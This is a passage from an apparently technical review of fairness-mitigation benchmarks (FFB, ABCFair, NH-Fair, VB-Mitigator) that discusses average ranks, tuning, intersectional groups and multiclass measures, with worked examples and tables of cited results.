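*Software Fairness Dilemma* leaves LTDD out of its two-attribute experiments for similar reasons, but this doesn't affect the other methods' results, because the study counts each method's effects separately. In the single-attribute experiments, the selection rate of the less privileged group rose significantly in 164 of 256 results (64.1%). Without LTDD, it would be 147 of 224 (65.6%). With two attributes, the figure for the least privileged of four groups is 67.9%, so leaving LTDD out makes little difference to the comparison between the two settings.

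Readers can easily lose track of which methods were compared. The study's discussion of the two-attribute results refers at one point to "all eight methods studied", although only seven were included.

Zhang and colleagues left out methods that need a person's group at decision time and methods that handle only two outcomes. The second exclusion makes sense for their three multiclass datasets, but not for Adult. They list the exponentiated gradient method and the method of Cho and colleagues among those they excluded, but both could have run on Adult. Cho and colleagues also say their model can work without the group as an input.

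The exponentiated gradient method is the most important missing baseline. Zhang and colleagues write that the in-processing version of their method, OptFair, resembles it in the binary case and differs mainly in the loss function. A comparison on Adult would have shown whether the different loss function improves the results. They could have added this one baseline on one dataset without changing the multiclass experiments.

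The third case, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), is a benchmark of mitigation methods for image models. Tan and colleagues tested OxonFair on six of their seven datasets. The seventh is FairFace, where the task is to predict which of seven ethnic groups a person in a photograph belongs to, and OxonFair doesn't support more than two outcomes. They report OxonFair's results for the other six datasets but leave it out of all their rankings.

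### How a missing method changes average ranks

To summarise results over several datasets, researchers often rank the methods on each dataset and average the ranks. A method with a missing result on a dataset has no rank there. One option is to drop the method entirely, as Tan and colleagues did, but this can change the order of the other methods' average ranks even though their scores stay the same.

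The table shows this with scores from the benchmark. The scores measure demographic parity, where higher is fairer, and cover the six datasets on which OxonFair has results. To keep the example small, the table includes only three other methods. Mixup blends pairs of training images, DFR retrains the last layer of a network on balanced data, and resampling changes how often different kinds of training images appear.

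| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | Facet | HAM10000 | Fitz17k | Waterbirds | Average rank without OxonFair | Average rank with OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 70.83 | 94.51 | 96.71 | 88.54 | 94.51 | 86.00 | 1.83 | 2.50 |
| DFR | 67.30 | 94.83 | 96.09 | 84.65 | 95.26 | 98.61 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Resampling | 67.39 | 95.34 | 93.96 | 85.05 | 93.31 | 90.93 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| OxonFair | 65.10 | 94.68 | 83.95 | 99.34 | 99.88 | 97.38 | – | 2.50 |

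Adding OxonFair to the comparison changes the method with the best average rank from Mixup to DFR. On UTKFace and Waterbirds, OxonFair ranks below DFR but above Mixup, so only Mixup drops a place on each dataset. On HAM10000 and Fitz17k, OxonFair beats both, so both drop a place on each. On CelebA and Facet, it comes last and affects neither method's rank. In total, Mixup drops four places and DFR two, which is enough to reverse their order.

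The effect also appears with all the methods in the benchmark. GapReg and MCDP both penalise differences between groups during training. Over the same six datasets, with the untreated model included in the ranking, their average ranks for demographic parity are 2.33 and 2.50 respectively. Adding OxonFair changes both averages to 2.83, so GapReg no longer leads MCDP.

These differences are too small to be significant under any sensible test. Tan and colleagues use Nemenyi's test, in which the difference required for significance depends on the number of methods and datasets. If each dataset contributes one score, the average ranks of 13 methods on seven datasets must differ by about 6.9. Dropping FairFace to include OxonFair would leave 14 methods on six datasets and raise the required difference to about 8.1. This gave them a reason to keep FairFace and leave out OxonFair. They could also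 have published a second ranking for the six datasets that all the methods share.

Another option is to give OxonFair last place on FairFace, which would penalise it for not supporting the task. That may be appropriate for a user who needs several outcomes, but it would mislead someone with a yes-or-no decision to make. Head-to-head counts between two methods avoid the problem because a third method can't affect them. Mixup and DFR, for example, each score higher on three of the six datasets, whether or not OxonFair is included.

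## One fixed protocol for every method

The comparison between MIFair and its baseline was hard to interpret because the two may have differed in batch size and other settings, as well as in how they reduce unfairness. One remedy is to use the same prepared data, splits, underlying model, training settings and measures for every method. Any difference in the results should then come from the methods.

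### Shared data and repeated splits

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018). Researchers had often combined the code that prepares a dataset with the code for their method, which made it hard to run another method on the same data. Friedler and colleagues separated the two. They ran four mitigation methods and four ordinary classifiers on the same five datasets with the same ten random splits, using two thirds of the records for training and one third for testing.

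At least two of the four methods accepted only a binary sensitive attribute, so the team prepared one version of the data with all racial categories and another with two groups, the privileged group and everyone else. Disparate Impact Remover, which adjusts features within each group, accepts both versions. Its accuracy was about the same on both with most classifiers, but with support vector machines it was consistently more accurate on the two-group version, perhaps because each group was larger. A benchmark that uses only the two-group version would therefore overstate how accurate Disparate Impact Remover is with support vector machines on data with more groups.

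No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and results for the same method varied widely between splits. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, one method seemed to offer the best balance, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much that Friedler and colleagues doubted whether it was a good choice.

Much of this variation is unavoidable on small datasets. One of the five, Ricci, contains the promotion results of 118 firefighters, so each test set has about 39 people. German Credit has 1,000 records, about 190 of them from the smaller age group, so a test set contains about 63 people from that group. If a model approves three quarters of each group, the demographic parity gap varies across splits with a standard deviation of about 0.05, because of chance differences in who is in the test set. Using the same splits for every method removes some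 of this chance variation from the comparison, but not all of it, because the methods make different decisions about the same people.

Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits and for more than one plausible way of preparing the data, which amounts to sharing a protocol but varying parts of it. They also advise against inventing new fairness measures, because many existing ones were strongly correlated in their experiments. That advice suits the binary setting better than settings with many groups, where summary measures often disagree.

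### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB), released in 2023 and published in 2024, because results from different papers were hard to compare. Five papers reported accuracies on Adult of about 0.85, 0.83, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.68, a spread of 0.17. Inconsistent data preparation probably explains only part of this spread, and some of it comes from the methods themselves. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate on FFB's version of Adult, which is better than the two lowest results. The representation-learning method that scored 0.70 also lost much of its accuracy in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, where all methods used the same data.

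FFB has 14 prediction tasks, ten on tabular data and four on face photographs. The program processes every tabular dataset the same way, rescaling numerical features and turning each category into a separate yes-or-no column (one-hot encoding). All seven methods are in-processing methods. Three penalise a gap between groups, two penalise statistical dependence between prediction and group, and two use an adversary. Han and colleagues chose in-processing methods partly because nobody had compared the newer deep learning methods systematically.

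Although FFB covers only two groups and two outcomes, it does measure the fairness of scores. One of its measures is the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions,

∫₀¹ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt,

where F_A(t) is the share of group A with a score of at most t. Unlike the difference in mean scores, this measure doesn't let gaps at different thresholds cancel. In the earlier example of three groups of four applicants, groups A and C had the same mean score, but the area between their distributions is 0.25.

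Before testing any mitigation, Han and colleagues checked which datasets contain enough bias to study. They trained models without mitigation in ten trials with different splits and seeds. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with standard deviations.

| Task | Attribute | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Gender | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 | Biased |
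| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 29.0 ± 6.7 | Biased |
| Newer census data (income) | Gender | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.6 | Biased |
| German Credit | Age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 18.0 ± 10.7 | Biased but unstable |
| Bank | Age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 10.7 ± 5.7 | Biased but unstable |
| Older census data (income) | Race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 6.6 ± 5.8 | Too little bias |
| Newer census data (employment) | Gender | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.2 | Too little bias |

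The check is useful, but its verdicts depend on the fairness notion used. The employment task has almost no demographic parity gap between men and women, but its equalized odds gap is large and has the smallest standard deviation in the table. Someone who cares about error rates would have good reason to keep the task. Han and colleagues say their verdicts are only recommendations and that the measure should suit the application.

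In the main comparison, the method with the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness was HSIC, which had not been a popular baseline. HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion and compares every pair of people in a training batch. For n people, the penalty is

(1/(n − 1)²) Σ_i Σ_j K_ij L_ij,

where K_ij measures how similar the predictions for persons i and j are, and L_ij how similar their groups are. Both are centred so that every row and column averages zero. The penalty is large when people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group. HSIC did best on tabular data and less well on images.

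For most methods, a higher fairness strength produced a smaller gap, as intended, but the results for adversarial debiasing were scattered across the plots. On tabular and image data, fairness also fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so when an experimenter stops training can affect the reported gap. Han and colleagues stop every run by the same rule, once the learning rate has fallen below a set value.

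The evidence for HSIC's overall lead has a weakness. To pool the datasets, Han and colleagues divided each result by the untreated model's result. Narrowing the demographic parity gap by 0.18 percentage points therefore counts as an improvement of about 1% on Adult. It counts as a 100% improvement on the task of predicting who has moved house, because the untreated gap between men and women there is only 0.18 points. The tabular-data plots pool nine datasets, including three that Han and colleagues had marked as having too little bias for either attribute.

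### The ranking after tuning

Fixed settings can favour the methods they happen to suit. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Different Horses for Different Courses* by rerunning FFB's code with all seven methods on seven tabular datasets. For each dataset, they tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture, with three fairness strengths and several random seeds. On Adult, batch sizes ranged from 128 to 4,096 people and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1.

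With FFB's settings, HSIC had the best trade-offs on Adult. With other settings, Prejudice Remover and DiffDP (which penalizes the demographic parity gap) did as well as HSIC or sometimes better. When both the batch size and the learning rate were high, most methods that had done well with other settings failed to converge, while adversarial debiasing and LAFTR scored well on fairness. Such settings are unusual, but someone who needs a model after very few training steps might use them.

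The pooled ranking also hid differences between datasets. HSIC was not the clear winner on COMPAS or German Credit, where the default batch contains 32 people. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the small batches explain HSIC's weaker results. This fits the way the penalty works, because it compares pairs of people within a batch. A batch of 32 has 496 pairs, whereas the default batch of 1,024 on Adult has more than half a million.

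Han and colleagues' explanation for LAFTR is less convincing. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. They argue that one-hot encoding makes it harder to learn a representation because it creates many input columns, and that COMPAS has the fewest. But by their own description of the data, COMPAS has 405 columns, compared with 101 for Adult, 62 for Bank and 58 for German Credit. Training LAFTR on the same dataset with two encodings would test the idea directly.

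Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the undominated models of each method across all settings. HSIC no longer stood out, because Prejudice Remover and DiffDP also had excellent trade-offs on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on German Credit. They conclude that most methods perform comparably after tuning, and that users should also consider other properties. The table shows two of these for the default settings. "Ambiguity" is the share of people whose decision differs between similarly accurate models produced by the same method.

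| Method | Training time, Adult | Training time, newer census income data | Ambiguity, Adult | Ambiguity, newer census income data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 10 s | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| DiffDP | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 10 s | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| HSIC | 2 min 0 s | 9 min 50 s | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Prejudice Remover | 2 min 0 s | 10 min 0 s | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 50 s | 0.47 | 0.49 |

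Based on these figures, DiffDP is the most attractive of the three leading methods because it adds almost no training time. Prejudice Remover is a poor choice for the census data if arbitrary decisions are a concern, because three quarters of people could get a different decision from another equally accurate model.

The finding that the methods are comparable calls for some caution, especially on German Credit. Ganesh and colleagues describe no separate validation data for choosing the undominated models, and each method gets 21 tries per seed, from seven settings at three strengths. In Han and colleagues' trials on German Credit, the untreated model's demographic parity gap averaged 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the 21 tries vary that much, the smallest gap would be close to zero by luck, with any method or none. The evidence from Adult is stronger because its results vary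 less.

Later studies partly support the objection. Tan and colleagues, who criticise FFB for tuning too little, tuned each method separately on each of seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. Most mitigation methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned model with no mitigation. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model during training) and its learning rate affected fairness and accuracy, while batch size and network depth mattered less.

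Tan and colleagues also show why tuned comparisons need separate test data. DFR improved performance for both groups on the validation data of all seven datasets, but on the test data of only two. RandAugment, which applies random edits to training images, was the only method to improve performance for both groups on all seven test sets. Tan and colleagues recommend it as a way to gain both fairness and accuracy, although the performance gap between groups grew on five of the seven datasets.

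Other evidence suggests that tuning sometimes matters little. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares mitigation methods on synthetic tabular data, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of people in the original records. It tried 25 combinations of settings for each in-processing method, and the trade-offs changed only slightly. However, it kept the fairness constraints and their permitted violations fixed, and changing those would probably have had a larger effect. The added noise might also hide differences that tuning would reveal on the original data.

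Settings also seem to need tuning for each dataset. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) looked for settings that make ordinary models fair on any dataset and found none. For logistic regression, the settings that mattered most for fairness changed with the causal relationships between the features.

### Comparing methods with different underlying models

A benchmark can let every method try the same number of settings, rather than giving them all the same settings. Cruz and Hardt did this with 20 algorithms, made up of four ordinary types of model and combinations of these with five pre-processing or in-processing methods. In each of 11 experiments on six datasets, they trained 50 versions of each algorithm with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 11,000 models.

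The resulting models differ in quality before any fairness correction, so Cruz and Hardt need unprocessing to compare them. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.82 and an equalized odds gap of 0.20, while a model trained for fairness has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing the second model, which means resetting its group thresholds for accuracy alone, might raise its accuracy to 0.81. Its scores would then be slightly less useful than the first model's, even without a fairness requirement. The first model should therefore be more accurate than 0.80 when its thresholds are adjusted to a gap of 0.05. Cruz and Hardt checked such expectations on test data.

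They also had to relax post-processing so that error rates could differ between groups by up to a chosen amount, r. A model usually predicts better for some groups than for others, so exact equalized odds limits every group to error rates that the worst-predicted group can also reach, often by making some of the other groups' decisions at random. Allowing a difference lets each group stay closer to its own best threshold. For each value of r, a linear program finds the most accurate solution. Popular packages lacked this option, which helps explain why earlier comparisons used exact post-processing.

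On all five census tasks, the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. On three of the five, that model had been trained with a fairness method. In these cases the fairness methods helped by producing better scores, and group thresholds then enforced fairness. One possible reason for the better scores is that some fairness methods use far more computing time. For example, the exponentiated gradient method took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees.

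This is a problem for benchmarks that fix the type of model. FFB uses neural networks for tabular data. In predicting commuting time, its untreated network had an accuracy of 66.4%, while Cruz and Hardt's best model reached 71.3%. The two used different samples, so the type of model may not explain the whole difference. But a difference of about five percentage points is more accuracy than many mitigation methods lose by enforcing fairness, and a ranking of methods based on networks may not hold for boosted trees.

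The two benchmarks can't show whether group thresholds are better than HSIC, because they have no mitigation method in common. FFB leaves out pre-processing and post-processing, and Cruz and Hardt tested neither HSIC nor adversarial debiasing. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) fills part of the gap with a standard protocol for pre-processing methods, demonstrated with four methods on five tabular datasets. The protocol measures bias in the data before and after pre-processing, and in the predictions of models trained on each version.

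How well thresholds work also depends on how one applies them. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* tested Fairlearn's threshold method and Calibrated Equalized Odds, and found that neither was robust on every dataset. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's results, because they picked the most accurate of 1,000 models and allowed a range of gaps. But it suggests that a user who applies a standard tool to a single model may not get the same results.

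Thresholds also require knowing each person's group at decision time. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) avoids this by training a second model that corrects decisions using a person's score and other features. Cruz and Hardt's experiments don't cover such methods, so their result is of little use to a lender who isn't allowed to ask for an applicant's race.

### Users with other groups or outcomes

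A shared protocol removes differences in data, splits and measures, and giving each method the same number of tries reduces the advantage of careful tuning. But the resulting ranking applies only to the groups that the benchmark used. Cruz and Hardt covered the categorical format, with race in four groups, but they left out people from the smaller racial groups and did not test parallel attributes or intersections. FFB and the experiments of Ganesh and colleagues used two groups throughout.

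Friedler and colleagues also tested a combined attribute for race and sex on Adult. For all four methods, the ratio of selection rates fell between the ratios for race alone and sex alone. One method's results varied much more between splits for the combined attribute than for either attribute alone, so its stability in the two-group experiments was misleading. For methods that accept only two groups, the combined attribute is reduced to White men and everyone else, which hides any difference between groups such as White women and Black women.

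The choice of groups during training can matter as much as the choice of method, but a protocol that fixes the grouping can't show its effect. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that some groupings led to worse results than no mitigation. In some cases, the best way to improve fairness for one set of groups was to train with a different set.

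Settings that suit two groups may also fail with more. In a batch of 32 people, HSIC has about 124 pairs within each group if there are two equally common groups, but only three or four if there are 12. If small batches explain HSIC's weaker results on COMPAS, more groups could have the same effect on larger datasets, but nobody has tested this in FFB.

Only Tan and colleagues' benchmark includes a task with more than two outcomes, which is to sort the faces in FairFace into seven classes. GapReg had the smallest accuracy gap on three of the six yes-or-no tasks. On FairFace its gap was 1.92 percentage points, the second largest of the 13 models compared and more than twice that of the untreated model. The number of outcomes may not explain this larger gap, because FairFace is a single dataset and the untreated gap was already below one point. Still, a user with seven outcomes has little reason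 to choose GapReg based on its binary results.

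## Protocols that state and vary the setting

A user whose data has six racial groups, or whose model produces scores that a human will read, needs a comparison of methods in that setting. Defrance and colleagues designed ABCFair for this purpose. The user chooses the groups, the fairness notion and the type of output, and ABCFair lists how well each method does. It includes ten mitigation methods, seven fairness notions, three group formats (binary, parallel and intersectional) and two output types (scores and decisions). It doesn't vary the number of outcomes, because all its tasks are yes-or-no.

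### How ABCFair runs a comparison

One of the tasks, ACSPublicCoverage, is to predict whether someone has public health insurance. It uses 1,138,289 records from a US census survey, with sex, age and race as sensitive attributes. For the intersections, Defrance and colleagues split age at the average and merge the smaller racial categories. The underlying model is always a neural network. Defrance and colleagues chose its size and training settings once per dataset, using a model without mitigation, and kept them for every method. The evaluator turns scores into decisions using a threshold of 0.5.

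Each notion requires one rate to be equal across groups. The seven rates are the selection rate, the true positive rate, the false positive rate, precision, accuracy, the F1 score and the false omission rate (the share of rejected people who are in fact qualified). The violation is the largest relative deviation of any group from the overall rate:

max_q |rate of group q / overall rate − 1|.

In the earlier loan example, the selection rates were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20 and the overall rate was 0.50, so the violation is |0.20/0.50 − 1| = 0.6. Merging the Asian and Black applicants into one group reduces the violation to zero.

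The program runs each method at several fairness strengths, with five random seeds each. The user then sets a limit on the fairness violation, and the program reports the best performance among the strengths that stay below it. Suppose a method has an accuracy of 0.79 with a violation of 0.40 at a low strength, 0.78 with 0.22 at a medium one, and 0.74 with 0.08 at a high one. The table shows 0.78 for a limit of 0.25, 0.74 for a limit of 0.10, and a dash for a limit of 0.05, because no strength stays below 0.05.

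A dash can mean either that the method cannot meet the limit or that nobody tried a suitable strength. On ACSPublicCoverage, Defrance and colleagues manually added two to six strengths per method to fill these gaps, and they list this manual search as a limitation.

The methods differ in what they support. All ten accept two groups.

| Method | Stage | Categorical | Parallel | Can target equal opportunity | Output it optimises |
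|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Repairer | Pre-processing | Yes | No | No | Changes data only |
| Label Flipping | Pre-processing | Yes | No | No | Changes data only |
| Prevalence Sampling | Pre-processing | Yes | No | No | Changes data only |
| Learning Fair Representations | Pre-processing | No | No | No | Scores |
| Fairret Norm | In-processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Scores |
| Fairret KL | In-processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Scores |
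| LAFTR | In-processing | Yes | No | No | Scores |
| Prejudice Remover | In-processing | Yes | No | No | Scores |
| Exponentiated gradient | In-processing | Yes | No | Yes | Decisions |
| Error Parity | Post-processing | Yes | No | Yes | Decisions |

The two Fairret methods add an unfairness penalty to the training loss. Error Parity is Cruz and Hardt's group-threshold method. If a method doesn't support a format, ABCFair trains it in one it does support and still measures the violation in all three formats. The parallel results therefore compare two methods that can train for the parallel format with eight that cannot.

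### One untreated model, three levels of unfairness

The untreated model for ACSPublicCoverage has these violations, as printed in the paper:

| Fairness notion | Binary | Parallel | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity of scores | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity of scores | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Demographic parity of decisions | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In the binary format, both groups' mean scores are within 4.6% of the overall mean. Yet for at least one combination of sex, age and race, the mean score is 48% above or below it. With a limit of 0.05 (5%), a user who checks only the two groups would leave the model as it is, even though the violation for that combination is nearly ten times the limit. The dataset has more than a million records, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

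The last row contains the contradiction mentioned earlier, because the intersectional violation can't be smaller than the parallel one for the same decisions. The two numbers seem to be swapped, but switching them back would conflict with the results printed below them. Seven of the ten methods have a dash for intersections with a limit of 0.75, including some that ran at strengths that hardly change the model, such as 0.0001 for Fairret Norm. If the untreated model had a violation of 0.50, these runs should easily have stayed below 0.75.

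Defrance and colleagues also write that their highest limits correspond to the untreated model's violation. For decisions, these limits are 0.50 for parallel attributes and 1.00 for intersections, so the parallel value of 0.50 is probably correct and the true intersectional value is probably close to 1. The printed 0.31 matches the intersectional value for equal opportunity, so it may be a copying error.

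### Methods that win on scores and fail on decisions

ABCFair measures performance by accuracy for decisions and by AUROC for scores. AUROC is the probability that a random person with a favourable label scores higher than a random person with an unfavourable one, counting ties as half. The untreated model has an accuracy of 78.8% and an AUROC of 81.2%.

When Defrance and colleagues measured demographic parity on scores, Fairret KL kept its full accuracy of 81.2% at every limit in all three formats, while Error Parity's accuracy fell to 68.0% in the parallel format. The results were very different when they measured demographic parity on decisions. The table shows the best accuracy below each limit, in percent.

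| Method | Binary, 0.10 | Parallel, 0.50 | Parallel, 0.30 | Parallel, 0.10 | Intersectional, 1.00 | Intersectional, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Repairer | 77.6 | 78.9 | – | – | 77.6 | – |
| Label Flipping | 78.8 | 78.9 | – | – | 78.8 | – |
| Prevalence Sampling | 78.8 | 78.8 | – | – | 78.7 | – |
| Learning Fair Representations | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fairret Norm | 78.9 | 78.9 | – | – | 78.6 | – |
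| Fairret KL | 78.8 | 78.9 | – | – | 78.5 | – |
| LAFTR | 78.9 | 78.6 | – | – | 78.1 | – |
| Prejudice Remover | 78.9 | 78.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Exponentiated gradient | 72.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Error Parity | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

In the binary format, seven methods are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, so a user would have little reason to prefer one. With parallel attributes and a limit of 0.30, only the two methods that optimise decisions meet the limit, and Error Parity is clearly the better of the two. Fairret KL, the best method for scores, never meets this limit, even though it can train for parallel attributes, unlike Error Parity. Error Parity can still meet it because a small violation across all intersections guarantees a small one for each separate attribute.

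Error Parity's low AUROC probably has a simple cause. A method that returns only zeros and ones can't rank people who receive the same decision. Its AUROC is then

(1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2.

Suppose 30% of people have a favourable label, and a classifier selects 45% of them and 7% of everyone else. Its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.93 = 0.786, but its AUROC is only (1 + 0.45 − 0.07)/2 = 0.69. These values are close to Error Parity's results. The method makes good decisions but does not suit a loan officer who wants to rank applicants.

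Defrance and colleagues give the same reason for the exponentiated gradient method, whose AUROC is 71.1% even at the loosest limits. This explanation is incomplete, because the method also loses 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on decisions, the output it is supposed to optimise. With the strictest parallel limit, it performs no better than chance. Unsuitable training settings or the way the benchmark connects to the method's code could be responsible, so this result is weak evidence against the method itself.

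The pre-processing methods Data Repairer, Label Flipping and Prevalence Sampling have no result for equal opportunity of scores at any of the parallel limits, even 0.20, which is just below the untreated model's violation of 0.22. None of the three can target equal opportunity. LAFTR and Prejudice Remover can't either, but they meet the limits with some loss of AUROC. Learning Fair Representations meets some limits on scores with an AUROC of only 63.0%, which fits the large loss of performance that Cruz and Hardt found for this type of method.

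### Accuracy on biased and less biased labels

Choosing the most accurate method below a limit makes sense only if the labels are worth predicting. To test this, Defrance and colleagues used a dataset of 856 school students with two labels each. One label records whether the student succeeded, and the other is a guess by a person who saw some of the student's details. The team trained models on the guesses, then measured the models' accuracy against both labels.

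Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when scored against the actual outcomes. The methods with the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual outcomes.

Suppose, for example, that half the students in each of groups A and B succeed, but the guessers expect success from 60% of A and 40% of B. A model that reproduces the guesses exactly can predict the outcomes of at most 90% of the students in each group correctly. A model that predicts success for half of each group can be correct for every student, but it agrees with at most 90% of the guesses. A benchmark that uses only the guesses as labels would rank the first model higher.

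The evidence is limited because the dataset is small. A test set containing a fifth of the students would have about 171 of them, and an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Averaging over five splits reduces this error somewhat. The actual outcomes may also reflect unequal treatment at school. Defrance and colleagues call these labels "unbiased" to contrast them with the guesses, but accept that some bias probably remains. The reversal also may not occur on the census tasks, where the labels are survey answers about facts such as insurance rather than guesses about people.

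### NH-Fair and the cost of tuning

Tan and colleagues criticise ABCFair for covering only tabular data and for using fixed training settings, which may misrepresent some methods. For NH-Fair, their own benchmark of image models, they tuned each method on each dataset by searching 100 to 200 combinations of optimiser, learning rate and other hyperparameters, and averaged the final results over five runs. However, they mostly kept the problem setting fixed, whereas ABCFair varies it.

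In the main tests, every sensitive attribute has two values. Tan and colleagues reduced race in UTKFace to White and non-White, age in a skin cancer dataset to under 60 and over, and six skin types in another dataset to lighter and darker. Six of the seven tasks have binary outputs.

"NH" stands for "no harm", the idea that mitigation should not make the model worse for any group. Tan and colleagues first plot each ordinary model by its accuracy on the two groups. Their baseline is the model closest to an ideal point where each group has the best accuracy found for it. For each mitigation method, they then look for models that improve accuracy for both groups, and take the one with the smallest gap. If there are none, they accept a model that improves accuracy for the worse-off group but lowers it for the better-off one. Failing that, they choose the model closest to the baseline among those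 that lower accuracy for both groups.

Suppose the baseline's accuracies are 0.90 and 0.84. One version of a method reaches 0.91 and 0.85, and another reaches 0.89 and 0.88. NH-Fair selects the first, although its accuracy gap is 0.06 and the second's is 0.01. ABCFair's rule, with a limit of 0.02 on the accuracy gap, would select the second. Both rules are reasonable, but they can rank methods differently even on the same models.

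Tan and colleagues made these choices using validation data and then checked them on test data. The table shows the number of results for each method and dataset. It includes 13 methods, although the paper's text gives the number as 12.

| Change from the tuned baseline, test data | RandAugment | The other 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups improve | 7 | 22 |
| Only the worse-off group improves | 0 | 9 |
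| Both groups get worse | 0 | 39 |
| Only the better-off group improves | 0 | 13 |

Apart from RandAugment, the methods made both groups worse in 39 of 83 results (47%). If a method had no effect and each group's result were a separate coin toss, both groups would get worse only 25% of the time. The contrastive learning method FSCL did best of these, improving both groups on four datasets. Many of the changes are smaller than the variation between runs, so some results are in the wrong category by chance.

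The definition of harm applies to any number of groups, but the selection rule would be much harder to satisfy with more of them. By the same coin-toss reasoning, a method with no effect would improve both groups in one case out of four if there were two, but all groups in one case out of 256 if there were eight. Tan and colleagues ran a small test on UTKFace with groups formed by race and age. They found that gaps between intersections could be severe, and that suitable training settings reduced them without much loss of accuracy. The test doesn't compare mitigation methods, so how the methods rank on intersections remains unknown.

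### How NH-Fair measures seven outcomes

Tan and colleagues had to adapt both measures and methods for FairFace, where the task is to predict one of seven ethnic groups and the sensitive attribute is gender. Demographic parity compares only the rates of the positive class in the yes-or-no tasks, but uses the largest gap among the seven classes for FairFace.

They use "equalized odds" to mean the gap between women and men in the share of correct predictions, calculated for each true class and then averaged. With two classes, this is the average of the two error-rate gaps. With seven, it is what Putzel and Lee call multiclass equal opportunity, so it doesn't detect whether women and men are misclassified into different classes. The average can also hide a large gap in one class. If the model is 14 percentage points less accurate for women than for men in one ethnic group and equally accurate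 for both in the other six, the score falls by only two points.

These definitions leave little room for methods to differ on FairFace. Demographic parity scores, where 100 is perfect, range from 96.9 to 98.5 on FairFace and from 65.1 to 93.1 on CelebA. One reason is that each FairFace class covers only about a seventh of the people, so gaps in rates tend to be small. Average ranks still give both datasets the same weight.

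Tan and colleagues had to extend the penalties of GapReg and MCDP to seven classes, and used the multiclass definition of demographic parity by Denis and colleagues. The extended MCDP has the best demographic parity on FairFace, at 98.5. The extended GapReg scores 97.5, slightly below the untreated model's 97.6. GapReg's poor results on this dataset could come from the extension, and the experiment has no check that would rule this out.

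### Vision-language models and the wording of the question

NH-Fair also covers vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Tan and colleagues tested 12 versions from four open model families released in 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's best models. The models answered without training on the datasets. Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. In the LLaVA family, the average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 percentage points for the smallest version to 7.3 for the largest.

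With these models, the wording of the question is part of the setting. On CelebA, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had a gap of 1.8 percentage points between men and women when asked whether the person was "wavy-haired". The gap was 23.6 points when the model was asked to classify the hair texture as wavy or non-wavy, although its accuracy rose from 66% to 75%. Tan and colleagues describe such cases as exceptions, but a single one this large could change a ranking.

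The benchmark measures performance on two medical datasets by AUROC, which requires scores. The vision-language models that answer in text don't provide usable probabilities, so Tan and colleagues left them out of these two comparisons.

### One misleading cue or two

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for images, includes a task with two sources of bias. It puts 12 mitigation methods and seven datasets into one code base. The paper recommends reporting the accuracy of the worst group and the average accuracy over groups, because both measures work for any number of attributes.

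The datasets contain cues that usually correlate with the correct label. In Waterbirds, 95% of the images show the bird against the expected background, such as a waterbird on water. In UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender matches the label 90% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the five methods that use labels for these cues during training.

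| Method | Waterbirds (one cue) | CelebA (one cue) | UrbanCars (two cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 66.4% | 48.9% | 20.0% |
| Domain Independent | 91.6% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| EnD | 94.7% | 54.6% | 47.5% |
| Bias Balance | 93.2% | 85.7% | 66.2% |
| BAdd | 94.0% | 89.0% | 84.6% |

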